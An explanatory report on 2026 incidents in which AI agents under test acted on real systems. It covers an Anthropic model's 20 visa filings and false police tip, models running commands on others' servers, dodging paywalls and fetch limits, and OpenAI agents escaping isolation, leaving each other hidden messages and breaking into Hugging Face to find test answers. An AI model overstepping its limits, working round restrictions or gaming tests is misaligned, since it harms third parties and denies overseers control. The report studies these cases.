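# The Anthropic test model's visa applications and the White House directive on AI incidents

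## The incident in outline and the terms used to describe it

In October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. All were for nonimmigrant visas, which allow a temporary stay. Applying for one begins with an online form that anyone can open. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported the case for the news site Axios on October 9, citing a State Department official. The official said the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. The same day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a newly formed White House task force on AI, told AI companies in a statement to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm.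 Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this the task force's first "action" (quotation marks in the original).

The Force's leaders wrote of the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and did not mention visas. The phrase covers several cases Anthropic disclosed that week, including one in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

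### Agents, evaluations and live websites

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that text into actions. The developer gives the model a task and a set of tools for actions such as fetching a web page, typing into a field or clicking a button. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, such as the page's text or an error message, and the model writes its next request based on that result. This loop can run for hundreds of steps with nobody watching, and the website often cannot distinguish an agent from a human user.

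Submission is the most important step in the loop when a model fills in a web form. Typing into a simple form usually changes only the copy of the page in the browser. Pressing the submit button sends the contents to the site's owner, who then has a record to deal with. The Associated Press reported that an Anthropic model had submitted forms to an undisclosed government website "instead of stopping before submission" (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, carried by ABC News, 2026). That description fits the visa applications, although the AP did not identify the site.

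An evaluation is a test in which a developer or an outside body gives a model tasks to measure its abilities or behaviour. Each attempt at a task is a run, and most evaluations consist of many runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" challenge, which required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

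Anthropic's report of October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers incidents from ordinary work by its staff as well as from evaluations. One case arose during a researcher's statistics project. According to Axios, the State Department official attributed the visa applications to one of Anthropic's "testing models" but did not name the model. The phrase could mean an unreleased model being tested or a released one used for testing. Anthropic does use released models for testing. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was Claude Haiku 4.5, which has been on sale since October 2025.

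When a model has live internet access during a test, its actions reach real websites rather than copies. The UK institute turned this access on deliberately, which was its standard practice for cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected the model to the open internet. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that event as background to Anthropic's own similar incidents.

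In the Philadelphia case, the task included live web access because Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The State Department official did not explain how the test model reached the department's real site. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, wrote that practice environments had failed to load, which would suggest that the test mixed copies of websites with the live web. Neither Axios nor the Associated Press reported that detail, and a short article on a minor news site is not enough to establish it.

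Developers have practical reasons for testing agents on real websites. A working copy is expensive to build and maintain, because someone has to recreate the pages, forms and database, then update them when the original changes. A copy is also less realistic. Real sites time out, show pop-ups and reject dates in the wrong format, so an agent that copes well with a tidy copy may fail on them. A company that sells agents for use on the open web will also want to know how they perform there. Сизов (2026) notes in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that search and computer use are central to Anthropic's pitch that agents can serve any professional who relies on digital tools.

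Testers can also choose a middle option, such as letting a model read live pages while blocking requests that would send data, or limiting it to approved addresses. After the October disclosures, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and it moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

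### Transcripts, and what to call the incidents

A transcript is the stored record of one run: the instructions, everything the model wrote, and each tool request and its result. Developers can discover an incident in their transcripts long after it happened, because a large developer produces far more transcripts than its staff could read. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first selected those with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million, just under 2 per cent, for Claude to review.

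On September 9, Anthropic reported that its wider search had found no further cases as severe as the four already known. It discovered the police tip on September 28. This is consistent with the earlier report, because Anthropic rates the cases it disclosed in October as significantly less severe than the earlier ones. But a search for break-ins may well miss a form that a model filled in and submitted normally.

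Transcripts stay with the developer unless it chooses to share them. Anthropic was assembling some for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found the set its first search had missed. Without transcripts, outsiders have to rely on any record the other party kept. For example, after Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The State Department official has described the visa applications, but so far neither Anthropic nor the department has published a transcript or a copy of a form.

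The parties also use different words for the incidents. Anthropic calls them "unintended" actions, meaning that a model did something on a real system that its operators had not intended. For the British test it used "unsanctioned", meaning beyond the evaluation's intended scope. The Force's leaders wrote "fraudulent", Axios used "breaches" in its headline, and Gold wrote of "rogue behavior".

These terms differ in meaning. Fraud ordinarily involves an intention to deceive, but in the case of the police tip, Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task. "Breach" suggests that someone got past a barrier, but the visa form was open to the public and the official said that no system had been compromised. "Unintended" is the developer's word. It fairly describes what the operators wanted, but leaves open whether they should have foreseen the problem.

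### Timeline

- May 2026: An Anthropic testing model submits one visa application on the State Department's website.
- July 18: Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.
- August: The testing model submits 19 more visa applications.
- Late September: Anthropic discovers the incidents it will disclose in October.
- September 29: AI company leaders sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and President Trump issues an executive order renaming AI.
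- October 4: Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force, by the date that Cross gives.
- October 8: Anthropic tells the State Department about the visa applications.
- October 9: Anthropic publishes its report, and the Force's leaders issue their statement on incidents.
- October 15: The Force receives its charter.

The Force's leaders, relaying what Anthropic had told them, dated the discovery to late September. If that date holds for the visa case, the May application went unnoticed for between just under four and almost five months, and the August ones for between three weeks and two months. The interval for the police tip is 72 days.

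Anthropic did not notify everyone at the same time. The police say they were told on October 7, though Anthropic's report gives October 8. The State Department was told on October 8, and the Force's leaders say it was told on October 9. At least nine days passed between the discovery of the tip and when the police were first told, a delay that the Force's demand for immediate disclosure would rule out.

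### The accord, the executive order and the statement of October 9

Three documents from these weeks are easy to confuse, partly because two date from the same day and all three concern "Super Intelligence".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Six AI firms signed it with Trump on September 29, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up that day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord appears to be both the "constitution" in Basu's headline and the "memorandum of understanding" with AI developers that the Force's leaders mentioned on October 9.

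The executive order of September 29 is a separate text. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. This one officially rebranded AI across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). On that description, it covered what agencies call the technology, not what a company must do when a model misbehaves.

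The leaders of the Force issued the statement of October 9 and shared it with Axios. It is the only one of these documents that responds to the Anthropic incidents. In it, the leaders told AI companies to disclose incidents and carry out remediation, which means repairing the harm and preventing a repeat. Gold's headline of October 13 called this statement a "directive", and Axios called it a "mandate". Neither of these journalists' terms appears in the statement, where the leaders described a "process" that was "not optional" and an "obligation". A reader who takes "directive" to mean a formal presidential order will assume more legal weight than the text itself shows.

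### What the administration means by "Super Intelligence"

In AI research, superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) called it the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The headline of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) treats the change as an official renaming.

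When the Force's leaders wrote in their October 9 statement that "SI companies" must disclose incidents, they meant AI companies, and their "frontier SI labs" are the developers of the most advanced models. They were not limiting the demand to firms that have built something beyond human ability, or claiming that Anthropic had done so. Their use of "SI" covers Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model of its generation, and presumably also simpler AI systems such as spam filters.

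The task force also has several names. Its leaders call it the Super Intelligence Force or the SI Force, and Gold calls it the Super Intelligence Task Force.

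## The twenty visa applications

Most of what is public about the visa applications comes from the unnamed State Department official whom Curi and colleagues cited on October 9. The official said Anthropic had told the department the day before that there were 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department could presumably check those figures against its own records, but the official did not say whether it had. The department has direct knowledge of the official's other two points, that it processed none of the applications and that nobody compromised its systems.

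Anthropic did not name the State Department in its report of October 9. It listed four kinds of unintended action, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website", and wrote that some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company also did not say how many incidents there were or in what share of test runs they occurred. Readers therefore cannot check the figure of 20 against Anthropic's report.

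### How a nonimmigrant visa application proceeds

The online form for most temporary visas is the DS-160. The official did not name the form, but the description fits this one. Applicants enter their passport details, travel plans, work history and family members, answer a long series of security questions and upload a photograph. They then sign by clicking a button, which certifies that the answers are true. Applicants must sign the form themselves even if a relative or travel agent typed in the answers, with exceptions for children and people who are unable to complete the form.

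Submitting the form produces a confirmation page with a barcode, but does not by itself lead to a decision. The applicant still has to pay a fee and, in most cases, book and attend an interview at a US embassy or consulate. There, staff take fingerprints, and a consular officer questions the applicant, checks them against government databases, and grants or refuses the visa. For most visa types, the law presumes that applicants want to settle in the United States until they persuade the officer otherwise.

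A submitted form cannot produce a visa by itself. Somebody also has to pay, appear in person and present a passport that matches the form, and no report suggests that anyone did so for any of the 20 applications. A form that nobody follows up would normally go no further, whether or not the department's staff had noticed anything odd about it. The official's statement that none were processed is therefore good evidence that the applications led to nothing, but poor evidence that the department can recognise a form filled in by a model.

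The forms could still do some harm. Each one leaves a record in a government system, and consular officers can compare an applicant's answers with earlier forms. If a model entered a real person's name and passport number alongside invented answers, that person might have to explain the discrepancy at a later interview. Forms about invented people would mostly just clutter the system. Whether the filings broke a law depends partly on who or what signed them.

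### The model and its task

The fullest explanation of how a test could end in a real filing appears in DoNews (2026), *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件*, a Chinese technology site's summary of a New York Times article. According to this summary, Anthropic said the model was an unreleased research model, not one of its frontier (most capable) models. Its task was to fill in a mock government form. The mock form failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, and the model then went to the website that provides the official form and submitted that instead. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment to the Times beyond the company's post, so the explanation probably comes from the post.

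DoNews also describes a form that Anthropic had explicitly forbidden the model to submit. This is probably the same case, and it matches the Associated Press account of a model that failed to stop before submitting the form.

If so, the model departed from its task twice, first by leaving the practice form for the real one. A model could do this without recognising that anything important had changed, because developers build practice forms to resemble real ones. When a page fails to load, looking for the same form elsewhere is an obvious next step for a system trained to complete tasks. Cross similarly argues that agents are useful because they find ways round obstacles, and that the same persistence led this one to the live site.

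The second departure was pressing the submit button, which is harder to explain as confusion if the instructions forbade it. Anthropic has not published the wording of the instructions. The wording matters because an instruction to fill in the form but never submit it would apply on any website, while an instruction not to submit anything on live websites would help only if the model realised that it was on one.

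DoNews does not name the agency whose form the model submitted, so the link to the visa applications is an inference, though a reasonable one. The State Department official spoke of a "testing model", which fits an unreleased research model. The Times also covered the visa case. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the newspaper's statement that Anthropic's agents "filled out visa applications on the State Department's website". But Anthropic's cases involved several levels of government, and the mock form could have been a copy of another agency's.

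Two outlets make the connection explicitly. BRF's *Anthropic-KI reichte bei Tests falschen Mordhinweis bei Polizei ein*, an item from the German news agency dpa on a Belgian broadcaster's site, describes a model that was supposed to fill in practice forms but switched to the real pages when the practice forms would not load. It cites "media reports" for the visa applications. Cross gives the same account in more detail but cites no source. Neither adds independent evidence, since both could have combined the official's account with the Times article. The detail about the failed practice form can now be traced to Anthropic's own explanation, which makes Cross's version more credible than it would be alone. Anthropic's explanation likely covers the 20 visa forms, but this is unconfirmed.

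Both outlets also call the applications "incomplete", a word that does not appear in the official's account. The word does not fit a submitted application well, because the DS-160 system normally does not accept a form while a mandatory answer is missing. The outlets may have meant that nobody paid the fee or attended an interview, or that the model left forms half-finished on the site, in which case it did not really submit them. Because "incomplete" has no first-hand source, the official's "submitted" is the better guide.

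Sources also disagree about which model filed the applications. The headline of Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* attributes them to Claude Haiku. The article itself reports, citing Bloomberg, that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the headline seems to have merged the two cases. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months by May 2026, so it cannot be the unreleased model in the Times account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), published on December 5, attributes the police tip to a different model from the one that filed the visa forms. It cites no source for this, but the better evidence supports it.

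### "Fraudulent", "unintended" and "on their own"

The Super Intelligence Force, Anthropic and the New York Times each described the incidents in words that suggest something different about intent.

The Force's leaders wrote of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" without saying who committed the fraud. Curi and colleagues attributed the fraudulent use to Anthropic in their opening line. The company would have committed fraud in the ordinary sense only if someone there knew that false applications were going to the department and wanted the department to rely on them. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and an instruction not to submit the form would count strongly against it. Accusing the model of fraud would require some sign that it knew the site was real, knew the answers were false and submitted them anyway. The transcripts might show this, since a model often writes out its reasoning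 before it acts. More loosely, "fraudulent" could describe only the forms, which presumably contained false statements whatever anyone intended. The Force's leaders may have meant no more than that, but readers will usually take the word as an accusation.

Anthropic's word "unintended" describes the intentions of the people who ran the test. The task's instructions and the existence of a practice form would support it, and the Times account, as DoNews relays it, includes both. If that account covers the visa case, the word is accurate. The company could still have been careless in giving the model access to the live site, or in not checking where the model's forms had gone. The word also leaves open what the model was doing, because a model can choose an action its operators did not intend, even after reading an instruction not to take it.

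The Times wrote that the agents were "acting on their own". This is right in the sense that no report suggests a person told the model to apply for visas. But people at Anthropic wrote the task, gave the model its tools and started the runs, and the task was apparently to fill in a government form. The phrase could also be read to mean that the model had its own purpose in seeking a visa, but supporting that reading would take transcripts that show it pursuing an aim unrelated to its assignment. The account of the failed practice form suggests instead that the model kept working on its assignment in the wrong place.

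The headline of Moon (2026) on the technology site Engadget, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, uses stronger language. "Break into" may fit some of the other cases in Anthropic's report, in which models got past access restrictions, but like "breach" it does not fit the use of a public form.

On present evidence "unintended" is the best supported of these terms, although it is also the most convenient one for Anthropic.

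### How long the filings went undetected and undisclosed

Nobody has published the exact days of the filings, so the delays can only be given as ranges. In the table, "late September" means September 21 to 30. The shortest delay in each range assumes the model filed on the latest possible day, and the longest assumes it filed on the earliest.

| Applications | From filing to discovery in late September | From filing to disclosure on October 8 |
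|---|---|---|
| One in May | 113 to 152 days | 130 to 160 days |
| 19 in August | 21 to 60 days | 38 to 68 days |

The discovery dates are less certain than the disclosure date because the Force's leaders did not list the incidents they dated to late September. If the visa applications were among these, Anthropic told the State Department between 8 and 17 days after finding them, and most of the delay came before discovery.

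Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip 81 days after its model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called that delay "unacceptable". The State Department waited at least 49 days longer than the police to hear about the May application. The official whom Curi and colleagues cited did not publicly complain about the delay.

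The timing of the August filings is more troubling than the length of the delay. All 19 came after Anthropic started its transcript review in July and published the first results on July 30. Rijo reports that the review focused at first on cybersecurity evaluations, which are a different kind of task from filling in a government form.

The single application in May was also a missed warning. If it came from the same test as the later ones, which is likely but unconfirmed, Anthropic had at least two months to notice it and correct the set-up before August. The State Department also had the form throughout that time. There is no sign that its staff identified any of the 20 applications before Anthropic contacted the department.

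Anthropic told the Force that the activity had stopped and that nothing similar was continuing. Both this assurance and the number of applications are based on the company's own search of its records.

### What is still undisclosed

By early December, neither Anthropic nor the State Department had published the answers to several basic questions about the visa applications.

- **Whose details did the model enter?** A practice task of this kind would usually come with an invented applicant, so the names may belong to nobody. But no one has said so publicly. If real people's details were involved, those people would probably be foreigners, since US citizens do not need visas. The Force's leaders told Anthropic to help "affected entities and any harmed Americans", which might leave them out.
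- **Why did 19 of the 20 filings fall in one month?** One faulty practice page could have sent a whole batch of runs to the live site. Anthropic may also simply have run the test more often in August, or a single run may have submitted several forms. Cross writes that the model turned to the live site on two occasions, but the official gave totals by month and not the number of occasions.
- **How did Anthropic find the filings?** According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed most of its cases to the transcript review that started in July, but "most" leaves room for exceptions. DoNews has the company finding the problems in records of what its models did in July, which could not include applications from May and August and is probably a misreading of when the review began. Anthropic has not said whether the visa runs were in the wider pool of transcripts that it had searched by September 9, where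 the search could have passed over them as minor, or whether they were missing from it.
- **Did the model sign the forms?** The official said that it had submitted them, which on the DS-160 normally requires an electronic signature. Nobody has said whose name the model signed, which type of visa it requested or which embassy or consulate it selected.
- **What has happened to the records?** The department has not said whether it deleted the 20 applications, marked them as false or kept them as evidence. For anyone whose real details the model may have used, this matters more than the fact that nobody processed the forms.

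## The false police tip and the other actions Anthropic disclosed

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is the best documented of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, because both Anthropic and the police have described it. Anthropic published the main points of its instructions to the model and the text the model wrote. The police found the tip in their records and issued a statement. Nothing comparable is public for the visa applications.

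Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia Police Department set up to gather information on unsolved killings, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The department said the model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the web page, and it asked the police to get in touch. The department has not disclosed which killing the tip concerned, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

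### How the instructions allowed the tip

The accounts of the case do not explain why Anthropic wanted a model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, but developers often collect such examples to train or test agents.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic wrote in its report that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The list would have been enough on most pages, where a model could, for example, compare a shop's prices without buying anything or look up the date of a news article. But one run landed on a page with a tip form about an unsolved homicide. Sending a tip is the most obvious thing to do on such a page, so it was also an obvious example task.

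The tip broke none of the first four rules. The form required no login or account, and there was nothing to buy. Bot Mutiny reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty, which complied with the ban on personal data. That ban may be why the tip was anonymous.

Only the rule against "destructive" submissions could have stopped the false tip, and the instructions left the model to judge what counted as destructive. In computing, a destructive action usually deletes or overwrites something, and submitting a tip does neither. A false lead in a murder inquiry can still do damage, though, and the model might have classed the tip as destructive if it had considered who would read it.

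A ban on all forms would have closed the gap, but a model that could not submit any forms would produce few useful examples. The search box on a website is usually a form, and so are the fields for dates and destinations on an airline's site. A police tip differs from a search because a person may read the tip and act on it, but this distinction is harder to put into a short list of rules. Anthropic has not said whether it left forms off the list on purpose or overlooked them.

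### The spam filter and the police complaint

The police website flagged the tip as spam, which kept it from homicide investigators. Officials did not explain the reason to ABC News, but it may have been the empty contact fields or the vague wording.

If the tip had got through, it would have given an investigator very little to work with, because it contained no name, telephone number or description of a suspect, and the police had already named the street it mentioned. It would probably have taken up a few hours of someone's time. A tip that invented a car or a person's name could have turned suspicion on someone real. It is not clear that the instructions Anthropic has described would have prevented that either.

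The filter protected the investigators but also made the department less likely to notice what had happened. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them.

The police say Anthropic notified them on October 7, but a note at the end of Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete". TechCrunch, whose reporting Bot Mutiny summarises, wrote that Anthropic notified the department on October 7 and met with it the next day. Rosenberg's Philadelphia Inquirer article, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), also reports a meeting between police officials and the company. Both dates may be right if the note refers to that meeting.

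The "two-month delay" that the department called unacceptable lasted 81 days. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

The nine days between the discovery on September 28 and the notice on October 7 are harder to defend. Anthropic knew then that its model had sent the police false information about a murder. It could not see how the police had handled the tip, so it could not know that a filter had caught it and that no detective was working on it. Anthropic could have sent a short warning before the technical review was finished. It had moved faster in the summer. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had identified three cybersecurity incidents on July 24 and notified the affected organisations on July 27. It considers those incidents much more serious, which may explain the difference in speed.

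The police also objected to the tip itself. They saw no sign of a breach of their systems, but told the BBC that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as coming from a witness. In their statement, which ABC News quotes, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators" and demanded safeguards against incidents that affect city systems "without the city's knowledge".

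The public knows which police department received the tip because the department identified itself in a statement. CBS News quoted the statement, which described Anthropic's report as still to come. Anthropic then acknowledged in a note at the end of its report that the department had "self-disclosed today via their press release", a line Rijo quotes.

### The other three categories

Anthropic described three kinds of unintended action besides the submission of sensitive forms. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers. Claude Mythos 5 obtained data that the owners had restricted to people who had an access token or paid a fee. Several models, including Claude Opus 5, used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them.

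박정환's (2026) detailed Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, lists where Anthropic observed each kind of behavior. Several of the settings are well-known public tests. In BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, a model searches the web for obscure facts. LABBench2 has tasks from biological research, Humanity's Last Exam has difficult academic questions, and OSWorld has tasks on an ordinary computer. Other cases came from tests Anthropic wrote and from its staff's everyday use of Claude.

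None of these tests includes an instruction to attack anything. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30 and September 9, however, the models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told to break into systems, though not the real ones they reached. The October cases are milder, but instructions to attack don't explain them. The work was close to what customers use agents for, such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms, so a business that gives an agent a browser could run into the same problems.

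Many of the cases come from evaluations, partly because developers repeat their tests so often. A language model does not do a task the same way every time, so Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, 박정환 explains. This gives a reliable average score and also reveals rare behaviour. If a model does something in one run out of 1,000 on average, it has about an 86 per cent chance of doing it at least once in 2,000 runs.

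Web search benchmarks also normally run on the live internet. An offline copy of the web large enough for difficult searches is impractical, and developers have to run the test under the same conditions as their competitors to compare their models' scores. Most of the cases in the report came from these evaluations.

### How the review found the cases, and what the report omits

The transcript review that found most of the October cases began on July 23, five days after the false tip. After the cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic extended the review to every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those where Anthropic had deliberately turned on internet access.

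Anthropic first searched these runs for incidents as severe as the ones from the summer and found none. It then looked for less serious cases in which a model had interacted with a real website in an unintended way. This order helps explain why the tip took so long to surface. The run was not a cybersecurity test, and the model was supposed to be online and had not broken into anything.

Anthropic's staff were the first to spot the use of link shorteners, but the operator of one such service, da.gd, noticed it independently and contacted the company.

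The review continues. Anthropic is now scanning a much larger pool of transcripts that it considers lower-risk, along with records of its staff using Claude and of training in which the model has internet access. It plans to report any new cases.

Rijo points out that every finding in the report comes from Anthropic itself. The company did not disclose the number of incidents, their rate, or how many transcripts it had reviewed. The rate matters most, because ten false submissions would be a rare accident in ten million runs but regular behavior in a thousand. Anthropic describes its cases as "examples", so there may be others of the same kinds that it did not describe.

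Anthropic has published such figures before. Its September report gave four serious incidents in 9.2 million reviewed transcripts, or about one per 2.3 million. The October report does not allow a similar calculation, though there may be an innocent reason. A break-in is fairly easy to recognise and count, but it is less clear when an agent's use of a website becomes "unintended", and a search for minor cases will miss more of them. Even so, Anthropic could have given the number found so far and explained its limits.

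The missing numbers also weaken Anthropic's statement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The statement looks right for the police tip, because the police confirm that nobody acted on it. For the organisations Anthropic did not name, readers have only the company's word. Anthropic also says that, to its knowledge, none of the cases involved customer data or its internal systems.

### Persistence, and why it does not explain the tip

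Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This trait is useful in an agent when the obstacle is a broken link, but harmful when somebody has put the obstacle there on purpose.

The report also describes how training could produce such a habit. Models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score on a task. If a workaround earns that score, the model may learn to use workarounds elsewhere. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic has procedures to detect and filter it out during training, but regards evaluations as important for learning how a model behaves on tasks unlike those it trained on.

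Persistence describes most of the cases well. 박정환 notes that in all of them the model was trying to finish the task: when one tool was unavailable, it looked for another, and when data cost money, it looked for a way to get it anyway. The switch from a practice form to the real one, which probably led to the visa applications, broadly fits this pattern too. Finding out whether reward hacking caused the habit would require comparing models that were rewarded for workarounds with models that were not.

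The police tip was not a case of persistence, because Haiku 4.5 met no obstacle. The page loaded, the form was open to anyone, and the instructions did not forbid its use. The problem was that the model completed the task as given.

Anthropic describes most of the cases, but not the tip, as persistence. It says the model wrote the tip as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. On this account, the model treated the tip form as an exercise and wrote the kind of thing people write on such forms.

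The tip's text supports this explanation. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description of a suspect. It also asked the police to contact it but left no contact details. Both mistakes are easy to make when filling in a form with stock phrases, and someone who wanted the police to believe a false story would probably have avoided them. The evidence is still indirect without the transcript, which might show whether the model considered that real detectives could read the tip. Anthropic says its view of these cases may change with further analysis.

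The police described an AI system passing off invented information as a witness's. That is compatible with Anthropic's account, because the police were describing what they received and Anthropic was describing what the model was probably doing. Either way, the tip would have misled a detective who read it.

The two explanations imply different safeguards. Training a model to stop when it meets a restriction should reduce persistence, but it would not have prevented the tip. Preventing that would have required the model to recognise that the form went to real people, or software outside the model to block the submission.

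Anthropic thinks that it could also have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network in its tasks, according to 박정환. One more line about forms might have been enough to prevent the police tip. But in the case that probably led to the visa applications, Anthropic had reportedly told the model not to submit the form, and the model submitted it anyway. Anthropic also points out that vague tasks come up every day in real use. Few customers will list forbidden actions before asking an agent to do an errand. The company therefore relies on several layers of protection, including training and classifiers, programs that screen what a model reads or does for signs of trouble.

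### What Anthropic changed in its testing

In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and by early December it had not announced restoring it. Without that access, the company can no longer run live-web benchmarks under the same conditions as its competitors.

The measure is broad, but it applies only to evaluations that Anthropic runs itself, not to tests by outside organisations or the work of customers' agents. It also may not cover the kind of run that produced the police tip. News reports generally call that run a test, but a benchmark normally gives every model the same fixed tasks, and Haiku 4.5 was making up its own. 박정환 lists internal use among the settings for the form cases but does not say which case occurred where. If Anthropic counts the tip as internal use, turning off the internet for evaluations would not have stopped it.

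Anthropic is also moving its internal agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment", according to its report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny. One team can then set the network rules for every agent and keep all the records in one place, so that safety no longer depends on how each researcher configures a project. This should help with cases like that of Claude Mythos 5, which queried a state agency's database without paying the fee during a researcher's statistics project.

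Anthropic has also built tools to block unintended actions, and says that they stopped all the cases in the report when it tested them. This test was necessary, but it was easy because Anthropic already knew the cases. It does not show how well the tools would handle a new kind of mistake. Anthropic would also need to show that the tools can stop a false witness statement without blocking a hotel search. A tool that blocked every form would have stopped the police tip, but it would also make an agent nearly useless on the web.

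The company acknowledges that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, is not enough by itself, at least in the short term. Blocking tools and containment are meant to limit the damage when the training fails.

Conrad Stosz, an official at the AI oversight lab Transluce and a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told TechCrunch it was "encouraging" that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed more incidents. But he said the disclosure also showed why AI systems need credible checks by independent outsiders. His work gives him a professional interest in such checks, but the Philadelphia case supports his argument. The police could confirm from their own records that the tip existed, when it arrived and what happened to it, but they could not check which model had sent it, what instructions the model had received, or whether Anthropic's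 models had sent similar messages to other police forces.

An outside reviewer with access to the transcripts could check all of this, count the incidents, and calculate the rate that Anthropic left out. Even preparing for outside review has already been useful, since Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident through collecting transcripts for METR.

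## Earlier tests in which AI models acted on real systems

The visa filings became public after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations or people. Most of these cases were more serious than a false form, because the models were taking hacking tests and attacked real targets. Anthropic at first said that the models in its own incidents had mistaken real systems for a simulation, but it withdrew much of that explanation after experiments. Those experiments are also relevant to whether the visa model could have mistaken the State Department's website for a practice page.

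### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. The company uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but their machines could reach an internal server that downloaded software packages from the internet and supplied them to the machines. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to make this server contact the internet for them. They also left each other messages on it, so agents in runs that should have been separate could share discoveries and divide the work.

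The first message dates from May 12, during training, and an agent first got online on May 26. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had restored both the messages and the internet access.

Over the following days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and its staff linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, eight weeks after an agent first got online.

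The agents were looking for answers to the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the intrusion. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but thought the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

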